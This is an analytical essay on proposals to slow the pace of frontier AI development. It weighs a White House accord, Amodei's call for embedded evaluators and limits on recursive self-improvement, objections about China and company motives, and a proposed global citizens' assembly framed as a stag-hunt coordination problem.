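Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied "Dario is right". President Trump rejected the idea. In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) quotes Trump as calling it a "sick conspiracy" and criticises Altman and Musk for failing to answer him. Less than a week after Grech wrote that, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Secretary-General Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" the day before.

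The US government responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chip company Nvidia signed it, as did five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text under which companies police themselves, and which calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it, and Amodei called it only "a start". The accord brought in Google and Meta, neither of which signed the Paris declaration in November, but it did not set a pace.

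In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that legislation should require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier AI development more generally. He also called stopping or pausing AI neither feasible nor desirable, which is hard to reconcile with the pause his company had raised as a possibility in June.

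#### How much time a slowdown would buy

A slower pace would help the 24-month plan less than one might expect. If an agreement doubled the time that every improvement in algorithms took, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall sixfold over two years instead of 36-fold. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations set at the start would still be badly out of date by the end, when about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations would produce the same ability. Governments also could not use the slowdown to negotiate the rules unless they had already agreed on the slowdown, which would itself need rules and inspectors.

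#### Objections to pacing

The most common objection is that a slowdown would help China, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. On Raschka's figures, American companies that slowed down alone for a year could lose their lead several times over. In response, Amodei proposes to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while the two governments talk. That might preserve the lead for a while, but it gives Beijing a reason to distrust the talks.

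Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be dangerous without showing how large it would have to be, in which abilities, and for how long. A country slightly ahead on one model does not automatically gain military control over another, since factories, energy and allies matter too. If a small lead is worth less than Washington assumes, a slowdown is also less dangerous than Washington assumes.

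Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, points to the cost of racing to build the largest systems. A company might well welcome a collective excuse to spend less. This is a reason to look closely at any limit that would also protect the companies already ahead, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

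Aguirre objects from the other direction. He welcomes pacing but considers it insufficient without licences, liability and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

### Who should decide the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) focuses on who should set the pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he discusses Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. But a company that invites an evaluator in can ignore the evaluator's advice, and the evaluator can do little except publish it.

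This is a good objection to stopping at Amodei's first step but a weaker one to taking it, because a future regulator would need the same access and Amodei wants governments to make it compulsory. Until they do, each company decides how much risk to accept on everyone else's behalf.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a role for a global citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. This one would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

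Axios and many others describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang instead compare it to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Every hunter prefers the stag to a hare, and leaves to chase a hare only for fear that someone else will leave first.

In an invented example, two developers each gain 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains 1 and the one that races gains 3. Slowing down is then the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow down too. Inspectors who raised each developer's confidence in the other from 40 to 60 per cent could therefore change the outcome without punishing anyone.

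But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and confidence would not help. Which payoff is realistic depends on how much a government fears the technology compared with how much it values being ahead. Trump's statements suggest that he would race even if the other side held back, so Landemore and Tang's argument may apply to the companies but not, for now, to the White House.

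Landemore and Tang argue that assurance needs both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They do not think evaluators can be that witness while the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds. A rival company would have reason to doubt the evaluators' report, and a rival government would have more. An assembly with no stake in the race could look more impartial. It could also judge how much risk people should bear for the sake of faster cures or growth, a question that technical experts have no special authority to settle.

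It could not inspect a model, though, so its members would still depend on evaluators for the facts. Choosing the members would also be difficult. If organisers drew 100 people in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. This would represent people equally but differ greatly from the distribution of computing power, so the American government might dismiss the result. The Chinese government might try to screen its citizens before they took part.

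The assembly would also need somebody to act on its advice. France tried a national version in 2019 and 2020, when 150 citizens chosen by lottery drew up climate policies that President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". His government later weakened or dropped many of them. A global assembly would have no parliament to turn to. It would have more effect if governments that signed the September call promised beforehand to answer each recommendation publicly within a fixed time, and if they asked it a narrow question, such as what safety evidence a company should have to produce before it lets AI systems design their own successors.
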